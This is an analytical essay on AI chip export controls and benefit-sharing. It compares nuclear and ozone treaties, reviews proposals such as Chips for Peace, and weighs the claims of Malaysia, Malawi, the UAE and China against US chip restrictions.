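Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have been fairly successful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the explanation, since American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany also gave them less reason to build a bomb.

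The benefits are harder to judge. Around 30 countries operate nuclear power stations, but they mostly paid for these themselves. The IAEA runs a technical cooperation programme, which helps about 150 countries and territories with cancer treatment, crop breeding, pest control and similar uses of nuclear science. In the early 2020s its main fund had a target of roughly €90 million a year, or about €600,000 per country, whereas a large reactor costs several billion euros. The benefit also has less secure funding than the restriction. Members' contributions to this fund are voluntary, but every member must contribute to the agency's regular budget, which provides most of the money for inspections.

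O'Keefe (2024) writes in *Chips for Peace* that some people in the Global South understandably feel that programmes to share the benefits of nuclear technology have fallen short of their lofty aims. Many governments also complain that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Supplier countries decide together, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which equipment to sell, and in 2008 they exempted India from their usual conditions even though it had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that had complied with the treaty for decades could fairly ask what they had received that India had not.

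India's history also shows the risk of sharing technology too freely. The plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to the test.

No state could have imposed this arrangement alone. Sweden, West Germany and Japan had engineers who could have built a bomb, and inspectors could not enter their laboratories without permission. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments accepted inspections, an unprecedented degree of international control, because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. They also kept the right to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened their supreme interests. North Korea invoked this right in 2003, though Finke notes that the United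 Nations does not recognise its withdrawal.

### The fund that paid to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. At first, its main offer to developing countries was a ten-year delay for those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year. China and India stayed out. They expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy refrigerators and objected to paying extra to solve a problem that rich countries had caused.

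In 1990 governments met in London and agreed to set up a fund for developing countries that would cover "all agreed incremental costs" of complying. It began with $160 million for three years, and up to $80 million more if large countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The climate convention's promise to pay incremental costs came two years after this one. In simplified form, the fund pays a factory:

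incremental cost = cost of conversion + extra running costs for a limited period − savings

Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on new equipment, pays an extra $150,000 a year for chemicals for two years, and saves $200,000 because the equipment wastes less. The fund pays $1 million + $300,000 − $200,000 = $1.1 million.

The fund's committee decides which costs count as "agreed". Seven of its members come from developed countries and seven from developing ones. If they cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. The countries that receive the money therefore help decide which costs it covers, and the donors can't change the rules without them.

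Rich countries have put more than $4 billion into the fund since 1991. That is roughly $1 million a year for each of about 145 eligible countries, similar to the IAEA's technical fund. The results were much better. The world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances that the protocol controls, every member of the United Nations has joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. One likely reason is that the task was narrow. Engineers knew which factories to convert and roughly what it would cost, whereas nobody can say when a country has received enough of the benefits of nuclear science or AI.

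Critics have found several faults with the fund. It does not pay for factories that opened after July 1995 or for the share of a factory owned by companies from rich countries. Some of the substitutes it paid for turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for about six years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, even though the fund had agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production. Emissions fell again after the discovery, but the episode shows that donors need to keep checking what they have paid for.

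The protocol also penalised countries that refused to join by barring its members from trading the controlled chemicals with them. Buchanan and Keohane make the related point that a weak state's membership of the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary if staying out would be very costly. China and India were less vulnerable to the protocol's trade ban because they could make CFCs at home. They could also have cancelled out much of what everyone else achieved, so the rich countries improved the offer.

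Both treaties gave a share to outsiders who could have undermined the restriction. They are therefore better evidence of what states concede when they need each other than of what states believe they owe. Most countries cannot make advanced chips, so the US government can restrict their supply without their agreement. An excluded country that can withhold something, such as Malaysia's cooperation against smuggling, can more easily demand a share than one that has only a good argument.

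### Three routes for sharing AI

Dennis and colleagues describe three things that governments and companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds.

Resources include computing power, training for engineers, data and technical knowledge. Sharing them does the most to make a country independent, but recipients could use them to build dangerous models or pass them to someone who would. Each is also of limited use without the others. A computing cluster does little for a country whose engineers leave, and Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. They suggest that states could pool computing power, much as European states pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing, which a provider can monitor and withdraw.

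Access could mean cheaper subscriptions, subsidised use of a model through its programming interface, or open-weight models. In January 2025 a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least 20% of the average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, so cheaper models alone would not reach them. Open weights carry the greatest risk of misuse, because nobody can recall them.

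Of the benefits that could be shared, money is the hardest to turn into a weapon. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI profits and spend the revenue abroad, or buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. But Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. And OpenAI, which originally capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to a non-profit, removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

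Sharing technology could also encourage a race. If a country that is far behind receives enough help to catch up, it may compete for the lead and neglect safety to do so. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk projects, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for health or farming, while governments negotiate the rest.

The forms of benefit-sharing that are safest for the provider tend to be the least secure for the recipient, because a provider that can cut off access to a misused model can also do so during a trade dispute. Dennis and colleagues worry that a country that plans around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the provider breaks its promise.

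### Chips for Peace and conditional treaties

Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, especially with members in the Global South, and keeping non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk systems. They would use export controls on chips and cloud computing to meet the third commitment. An international organisation would set standards and inspect members, and states that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software.

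The proposal addresses several complaints about unilateral restrictions. The United States would have to regulate its own developers. Countries likely to receive benefits would take the lead in saying what they want, such as subsidised models, computing capacity, training or cash. Members might also set up procedures to limit unilateral action by the most powerful among them.

O'Keefe acknowledges that a country could take its share of chips or model weights and then leave, so the benefits must be useful to members but hard for former members to exploit. He does not know how to design such benefits. He also concedes that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Countries denied chips therefore lose more, so a share that might be adequate under the nuclear treaty could be far too small under this one.

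Other proposals concentrate on safety and treat benefits mainly as a way to attract members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which developers could train models above a threshold of computing power only if they passed audits. A network of national AI safety institutes could have training paused if it found the risk unacceptable. The possible incentives it discusses include shared technology for states behind the frontier and a scheme in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. With such incentives, the treaty would reward countries for joining and penalise them for staying out, as the Montreal Protocol does.

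Finke considers when a limit on AI should end, which matters to an excluded country because it loses out again with each generation of models. None of the comparable treaties Finke examined sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends limiting the computing power used for training for a fixed period, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with about four months' notice, because a company has built a frontier data centre in that time.

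Finke assumes, however, that the NATO countries and China sign this agreement and then press others to join. Brazil and Malaysia would face terms they had not negotiated. Even if an agreement between the United States and China greatly reduced the risk, Brazil could still ask both governments the same question about legitimacy.

### Does everyone have a claim to benefit?

These schemes mostly give a share to countries that join. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology without having to join anything. It contrasts two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, kept their obstetric forceps secret for generations while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Gabriel, who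 works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for following Volvo's example.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights begins with the Universal Declaration of 1948, which gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. If people cannot get adequate healthcare or education without a technology, those who control it may have a duty to provide it. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not think AI is yet necessary for most basic rights. They also accept that the duty may fall on states before developers, and that people's claim to the technology ends once their basic needs are met.

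Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from beneficence has no such limit. Someone who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost ought to do it, and sharing AI could do a great deal of good. The argument is weakest on cost, because frontier models are very expensive to build. They reply that the cost is small compared with the possible benefit, but acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too.

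Another argument for benefit-sharing is based on the luck of birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. This seems unfair, and new technology could reduce the gap or widen it. Many people would agree that the gap is unfair but deny that it creates duties for those who did not cause it.

Another argument is that developers draw on a "global tree of knowledge". They use centuries of mathematics and science and depend today on miners, teachers, taxpayers and people who put text online, so they owe something in return. Nozick denied that people must pay for public goods they merely receive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies exploit knowledge on an industrial scale rather than passively receiving it. They find it harder to show that everyone has contributed, including young children and the inhabitants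 of remote islands. They reply that, in practice, nobody can separate the contributors from the rest, so it is best to share with all.

The final argument is about the world economy, whose rules ought to be fair because they shape people's lives and nobody can easily opt out. Yet rich countries often protect their own industries while poorer ones face open competition. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that those who profit from an unfair system should help fix it, and that technology is an unusually powerful way to do so. They accept that the main duty may belong to governments, and that philosophers disagree about how much equality justice requires between countries.

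They describe the result as a *pro tanto* claim, meaning it has real weight but other considerations can outweigh it. They do not say how much each person should get. Inventors may earn more than others, as long as they do not keep the benefits to themselves. The claim is also separate from any right to a say in governing the technology.

If they are right, the restricting state can no longer assume that excluded countries have no claim to anything others made. But a claim to benefit from AI does not entitle a country to particular chips. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that dangerous knowledge may have to stay restricted, and suggest delivering the benefits through safer tools and services instead. The US government could therefore refuse a Brazilian university's order for chips and still satisfy the claim by giving Brazilian hospitals a good diagnostic model.

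Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give only one sentence, in a list of further arguments, to the argument most relevant to excluded countries, which is that advanced technologies expose many people to risk and developers may owe them something for it. Brazilians, for example, live with the risk from American models whether or not they share in the gains. A claim based on this argument would not depend on disputed theories of global equality.

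### Dependence and purchased consent

Some critics doubt that benefit-sharing would help excluded countries much. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn that it could reproduce dependence and concentrate more power in the United States and China. They point to global health, where poorer countries supply genetic samples for research but usually fail to get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. They also cite space exploration, which has left most countries behind even though the United Nations said it should benefit all humankind.

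American policy advice gives their worry some support. CNAS (2025) recommended supporting useful AI applications abroad, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". This could make the world safer because fewer countries would build large clusters. A Brazilian minister could also reasonably see it as a plan to give Brazil enough AI that it never builds its own. Dennis and colleagues mention contracts that would forbid a recipient from developing competing models or require it to use only the provider's cloud.

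Not all dependence is bad, since most countries import their aircraft and medicines and are better off for it. The danger is greatest when one government controls most of the suppliers. A country can reduce that danger by keeping suppliers in different producing countries, as Woodward and Rogoyski advise.

States can also share benefits in exchange for agreement. The Carnegie Endowment advised the Trump administration to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". Such exchanges are not wrong in themselves, but a country's consent is worth much less if the state offering the chips has blocked the other suppliers, as with Bruno's pump.

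Who consents also matters. Buchanan and Keohane deny that an undemocratic state's consent can confer legitimacy, so on their view the United Arab Emirates' acceptance of US terms adds little to the legitimacy of American controls. Even a democratic government may accept such terms to get a data centre that benefits a few investors.

Separating the share from political demands could help limit these problems. A provider can reasonably require a hospital to protect a model from theft, because that reduces the risk. The same reason would not justify requiring the hospital's government to vote with the United States at the United Nations. If a country could refuse the political demand and keep a basic level of access, its agreement would mean more. A state could still offer extra chips for extra help, as long as everyone called this a purchase and not benefit-sharing.

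Wiaterek and Snoeij think excluded countries should look for bargaining power. They suggest India as a possible champion, describing it as the largest open market for technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market. India might win better terms for other countries too, but its government could equally use that power to get a good deal for itself.

### What governments and firms offer

The main American offer is a sales programme. Since October 2025, the Commerce Department has promoted "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications from American companies, which buyers pay for, perhaps with a loan. Government financing for such purchases was small in the past. Dennis and colleagues report that the US export bank authorised nearly $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023. In 2024 the Biden administration and its partners pledged $100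 million to help developing countries use AI and build skills, about a tenth of the price of one cluster of 13,000 advanced chips.

The United States also uses AI to build alliances. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion piece, reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led diplomatic framework within 48 hours of each other in January, and presents this as something decades of diplomacy had failed to achieve. If so, AI has benefited the region, but countries with little to offer such an alliance will not benefit in the same way.

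China talks about sharing more openly. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative names "shared benefits" as one of three fundamental principles, and Dennis and colleagues describe commitments to support infrastructure and provide AI products in poorer countries. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. So far, China's most useful contribution has probably been its companies' open-weight models, though no treaty obliges those companies to keep releasing them.

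AI companies offer free versions of their chatbots in most countries, and some invest in individual countries. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya in 2024, including a laboratory for local developers in Nairobi. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a global fund for AI. If rich countries paid for the fund and recipients helped to run it, it could resemble the ozone fund more closely than anything the United States, China or the companies now offer.

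None of these offers gives a country a share in return for being excluded by a restriction, and the provider can withdraw most of them. But many people in excluded countries already get a lot from AI without any sharing scheme. Dennis and colleagues ask whether such schemes might be redundant if markets spread the benefits. They may well be redundant for a student in Recife with a free chatbot, but not for the university, which could have bought its chips on the market if the US government had not refused permission. It could try to buy an American package instead, but it would still need permission from the office that turned it down.

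## Why excluded countries do not all have the same claim

A restriction can deny two countries the same number of chips and give only one of them a serious complaint. Since 2022, the US government has at various times restricted, or planned to restrict, access to chips for Luxembourg, Malaysia, Malawi, the United Arab Emirates and China. These countries differ in what they stood to lose, how badly they needed it and what they had done to make a restriction necessary.

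The table shows how strong five claims are for each country. A country has a strong harm claim if the restriction sets it back by stopping sellers who are willing to supply it, and a strong contribution claim if it did little to create the risk. The strength of its need claim depends on how much its people would suffer without AI. The last two columns show how strong its case is for compensation and for a share of the gains.

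| Country | Harm | Contribution | Need | Compensation | Share of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich ally outside the top tier (Luxembourg) | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Suspected transit country (Malaysia) | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Poor country with few data centres (Malawi) | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Wealthy buyer (United Arab Emirates) | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |
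| Rival developer (China) | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial |

### Luxembourg and Malawi

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given every middle-tier country the same cap of about 49,900 H100s, whatever its population. That is one chip for every 14 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India, so Luxembourg had little reason to complain about the size of its cap. Its grievance, like Poland's, was that the US government put it in a lower tier than its neighbour Belgium, although both are founding members of NATO and neither is an obvious smuggling risk. The proper remedy is a place in the top tier rather than money. Luxembourg, like Switzerland, has done little to create AI risk but would have to pay into any fund based on ability to pay.

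Most people in Malawi have no electricity at home, and nobody was going to build a 50,000-chip cluster there by 2027, so the cap would have had almost no effect on the country. Access to models matters much more. A nurse in a rural clinic may have no doctor nearby, but she can use a phone to ask a model about a dose. If she lost access, her patients could suffer more than patients in Luxembourg, where hospitals have doctors and can pay for another supplier. Malawi therefore has a strong claim to reliable access, and to a model that works well in Chichewa, its most widely spoken language. By the earlier estimate, adapting a model to a language costs a few million dollars.

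But this claim has little to do with the restrictions. It would be just as strong if the US government had never restricted chips, and Malawians could make it against any rich country. A Malawian minister who asked for compensation for the restrictions would probably lose the argument, because US officials could ask which chips Malawi had tried to buy. Malawi also has little to bargain with, whereas Malaysia, which is far richer, can at least offer to catch smugglers.

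### The five-country rule and the evidence behind it

For most of 2025 and 2026, Malaysian companies could import advanced chips without an American licence. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement formally remained in place, but officials enforced it only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed states, according to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the US Federal Register in July 2026.

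The rule of 19 November 2026 changed this for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes them as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and requires a licence to send them advanced chips. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the Bureau receives the required reports. Google, which has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, can therefore import chips without the licence that a Malaysian university needs. As with the Diffusion Rule's allowances for American companies, closer supervision may partly justify the exemption, but the exemption also gives these companies an advantage over local competitors.

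The other main part of the rule limits how much computing power data centres anywhere can provide to Chinese companies without a licence. The limit starts at 12 million TPP, which at the conversion rates used earlier is about 760 H100s, or 200 GB300s in fewer than three racks. Morrison Foerster adds that an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres, or by importing the chips for one customer and later switching them to a Chinese one. Commercial recommender systems are exempt, so a Chinese retailer can still rent chips in Johor to recommend products to its customers, but a Chinese AI company would need a licence to train a large model there.

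The best-known evidence of diversion concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports allegations that Megaspeed sent more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region, enough to buy about seven clusters of 13,000 top chips each. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. Indonesian officials raided its Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request and found unused server racks with the processors missing. This suggests that the chips were never installed there, but it does not show where they went. On 24 November the US government put Megaspeed and six related firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist.

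None of these allegations involves Brazil. The Bureau may have other evidence about Brazilian buyers, but a university in São Paulo that needs a licence partly because of diversion risk deserves to know what it is.

Smuggling also differs from renting computing power, which was how most Chinese companies used Malaysian data centres. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. US rules had long allowed such rentals, and Nvidia let its cloud partners do up to 49% of their business with Chinese customers. A Malaysian company that stayed within these limits in 2025 was not evading anything. The Bureau now takes a stricter view of some of these earlier arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls its legal claims about them "contestable".

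### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Singapore's police and customs officers had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, according to *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position* (Yew, 2026). This is a good answer to the charge that the government had ignored the problem. On 12 November 2026, the Singaporean authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts for the investigation.

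Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help US officials check how companies use advanced chips inside Singapore, and thought his country could manage the effects of tighter rules, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). But most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries, and some never enter Singapore. Wong said his government had "no control, no visibility" over how buyers in those countries used them. It would share information but could not enforce American rules abroad.

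Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres, and Indonesia's government asked its industry how the rule would affect investment.

Malaysia's response was less consistent. The country needs no licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to re-export American ones. It does not require data centres to disclose their customers. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country, and denied that it had cleared anyone.

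After the US rule appeared, Johari asked American officials to clarify it and promised to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once he had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). When the blacklist followed, his ministry had data-centre operators told not to host, serve or lease space to the seven firms.

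On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. He would not accept one that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He was talking about chips made in Malaysia, whereas the new licences are for chips sent there. He left open how far Malaysia would go in policing its data centres' Chinese customers.

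### What Malaysia could lose

The 117 projects could draw up to 23,500 megawatts, nearly 17 times the capacity in the industry's estimate, so most of the boom is still only planned. Investors reacted quickly. The conglomerate YTL runs data centres as a partner of Nvidia, and the subsidiary that owns them lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November, as investors tried to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed. Bankers expected the halt in lending to last up to six months.

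The value of the approved investments greatly overstates the loss, because investors who do not build a data centre keep their money. Suppose the rule delays half of the RM123.5 billion approved in the first nine months of 2026 by six months, and that investors would otherwise have earned 8% a year on it. The delay costs them:

RM61.75bn × 8% × 0.5 years ≈ RM2.5bn

Cancelled projects would cost more, and would also take jobs and tax revenue from Malaysians. Some of these projects might have failed anyway. The industry already faced questions over financing and returns, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators may have signed up for large amounts of electricity before they had customers for it, to lock in the price, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. On the counterfactual baseline, the US rule is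 responsible only for the loss of projects that would otherwise have gone ahead. Investors may not know which those are for a while, because US lawmakers want to add further export controls to the annual defence bill, according to Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026).

Malaysia's claim to compensation also depends on the buyer. It has a strong claim for a hospital that ordered chips for its own scans, a weaker one for an operator that took the risk of relying on Chinese tenants, and none for a smuggler.

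### When is a country liable for weak enforcement?

A government becomes responsible for smuggling when it knows about it or avoids finding out, and does not try to stop it when it reasonably could. Its responsibility is greater if it profits. Similarly, if a tenant sold stolen bicycles from a rented garage, we would not blame a landlord who had no idea, but we would blame one who had heard the rumours, seen vans arrive at night and raised the rent.

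International law has a similar standard. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) it held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. It said that no country may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another country's rights. This rule would be hard to apply to chips, because the United States has no general right to have Malaysia enforce American export rules. US officials would have a better case if they could show that the chips were going to a weapons programme that threatened other countries.

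Singapore meets the landlord's standard fairly well because it began investigating early and offered to allow checks. It could still require companies that book chip sales in Singapore to report where the chips go, even if it couldn't verify every report.

Malaysia's record is mixed. It introduced export permits in July 2025, which suggests that the government cared about smuggling. But the lack of a formal request from abroad is a poor reason not to investigate a company when newspapers are already reporting allegations about it. Companies also had no duty to disclose their customers, which made it easy for the government not to know who they were. If this was negligence, it should reduce Malaysia's claim but not cancel it, just as a court may reduce the damages of a pedestrian who was looking at his phone when a speeding car hit him.

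The US government was careless too. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department opened a gap in its export controls in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The department took about a year to announce that Chinese companies' operations outside China would need licences, and it is unclear how many chips they obtained in the meantime. The Bureau now threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and other penalties. By that standard, the United States also tolerated a good deal of evasion, or at least allowed Chinese companies to get chips without having to evade the rules.

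### Should Malaysians pay for it?

Import restrictions would fall on people who had nothing to do with chips. A rubber-glove factory in Perak could lose its American customers because a company in Johor lied about its servers.

David Miller gives the best argument for placing the burden on such people. He imagines a factory that its employees own and run democratically, where the majority votes to keep using a process that pollutes a river. Miller thinks even those who voted against it should share the cost of the clean-up, because they benefit from the business and had a fair chance to influence the decision. Similarly, Malaysians elect their government and gain from the investment it attracts, so they may have to bear some of the consequences of its mistakes.

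The comparison supports charging Malaysia a modest amount at most. The factory's workers knew about the pollution, but most Malaysians could not have known who was renting servers in Johor, because the law did not require data centres to disclose it. Many Malaysians also gained very little from the industry. It would be fairer to charge the smugglers first, then the companies that profited from asking no questions. Taxpayers can reasonably pay for the ordinary customs inspections that any trading country needs. If the US government wants extra inspections that only its own rules require, it should pay for them, as rich countries agreed to pay the extra cost of cleaner technology.

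Blacklisting seven firms is much easier to defend than an import restriction, because it mostly affects the companies under suspicion. The US government can also remove them from the blacklist if the evidence against them turns out to be wrong.

### The Emirati exception

Four months before the five-country rule, the United Arab Emirates got much better terms. Since 10 July 2026, its government agencies, including its armed forces, have been able to receive advanced chips without a licence. The same terms apply to eight American companies with operations there, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and to two Emirati companies, G42 and its affiliate Core42. By contrast, a public hospital in Kuala Lumpur now normally needs a licence to receive them.

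Other companies in the Emirates still need licences, but they can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. The permission for the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau extends it. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again to keep their approval. This condition is a notable concession from a wealthy buyer that wants its own AI industry.

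The Bureau gives several reasons for this treatment. Two bear directly on the risk of diversion: the Emirates has developed its own system for controlling sensitive exports, and an American export control officer works there. The Bureau also mentions the country's military partnership with the United States and its investments there, which it values at more than $1 trillion. Military cooperation might make Emirati officials more trustworthy, but a large investment in American energy companies doesn't prevent chips from being smuggled out of Dubai.

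The Emirates now has little to complain about, because it can pay for AI without help from a fund and has already negotiated much of the access it wanted. However, its success strengthens other countries' complaints. The Bureau describes the Emirates as a global logistics hub, and if careful controls can make chips safe enough there, they might do the same in Singapore.

### China's claim

China has lost access to more chips than any other country, and it lost them because the US government blocked sales that companies were willing to make. So it has a strong claim to have been harmed. It is much less clear that anyone owes it compensation, because nobody has to compensate a rival for refusing to help arm it. China is one of the two leading developers of frontier models, and the US government has reasons to fear how the Chinese army would use the chips.

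That answer does not cover everyone in China. A hospital in Chengdu needs a diagnostic model as much as a hospital in Recife does, and its patients did not choose their government's military policy. If a provider can supply the model safely, the case for sharing it applies in China too, although in practice China's own companies can supply a good one.

China can also demand that American developers accept limits. The United States has much more AI computing power and therefore probably creates a larger share of the risk. A cap on China alone mostly looks like an attempt to win, but it would look like a safety measure if it also applied to the United States. US officials would reply that they trust their own companies more, but they can hardly expect Chinese officials to agree.

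The US government has weakened the argument for keeping China out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for H200s and similar chips with case-by-case review in January. Sellers may ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as they ship to customers in the United States, and buyers must screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The screening requirement reduces a security risk, and the volume limit may do so too. But the limit rises with American sales, which do not affect how dangerous a chip in China is, so part of its purpose seems to be to protect supplies for American buyers.

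A Brazilian university that wants H200 chips now needs a licence, as a Chinese buyer does.

### Shrimp, turtles and equal treatment

Two of the five countries have been through a similar dispute with the United States. The United States required its shrimp trawlers to fit their nets with a device that lets sea turtles escape, and it banned shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles comparably. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify a trade restriction, but found that the United States had discriminated unjustifiably between exporters. The case is known as Shrimp–Turtle.

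Fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean had three years to comply, while the four complainants had only about four months. US officials worked much harder to transfer the technology to the Caribbean group, and they negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. The Appellate Body also objected that countries applying for approval got no formal hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no appeal.

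In its ruling, the Appellate Body criticised the United States partly for insisting on essentially its own programme without asking whether another would suit local conditions better. The US government then agreed to accept different programmes that were comparably effective, and offered to negotiate and provide technical help. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001. Countries could therefore have different rules, as long as each had a fair opportunity to qualify.

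The chip rules do poorly by this standard. The US government says it has long worked with the Emirates on the Emirati system for protecting technology, while Singapore's investigators say they got little help with Megaspeed. The five-country requirement took effect almost immediately, and companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027, two months after it began to apply to them. Data centres that already served Chinese companies got 90 days, so some of the businesses closest to the danger had more time than a university that wanted to order chips.

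Malaysia would probably not win a case about this at the WTO. The turtle ban fell under an exception for conservation, which forbids unjustifiable discrimination. The national security exception contains no such condition, and the US government maintains that each state decides for itself when to use it. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, but still gave states considerable freedom to judge their own security needs. Shrimp–Turtle is therefore more useful here as a standard of fairness than as a source of law.

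### Should riskier countries get stricter terms?

US officials can fairly reply that the risk of diversion varies greatly between countries, whereas turtles drown in much the same way everywhere. Treating Malaysia and Luxembourg alike would either leave a smuggling route open through Malaysia or burden Luxembourg for no reason.

Different terms for two countries can be justified when their risks of diversion differ. Suppose, using invented figures, that checking an order for chips costs $100,000 and each diverted order does $10 million of damage. In one country 5% of buyers would divert their chips, and in another 0.5% would. If checks always prevent diversion, the expected benefit of checking an order is $500,000 in the first country and $50,000 in the second, so the US government should check orders only in the first. This treats the countries equally in the sense that matters, because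 the government applies the same test to both, which is whether the expected benefit of a check exceeds its cost.

The example leaves open who should pay for the checks. If buyers pay, the 95 honest companies in every 100 in the riskier country spend a total of $9.5 million because the other five are dishonest. Their location makes them harder to trust, but they have done nothing to deserve the bill. The case for compensating them is the same as for Nozick's epileptic driver.

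A country's average risk is also a crude guide to the risk posed by any one buyer, and the US government can be more selective. Under the Emirati arrangement, it approved particular agencies and companies and kept the licence requirement for everyone else. It could draw up a similar list for Malaysia or Brazil, with published security standards and a 30-day limit on decisions. It could then let a Malaysian hospital that accepted inspections buy chips while still refusing a company with hidden owners. If the hospital met every standard that G42 had met and still could not join the list, diversion risk would no longer explain why the two were treated differently.
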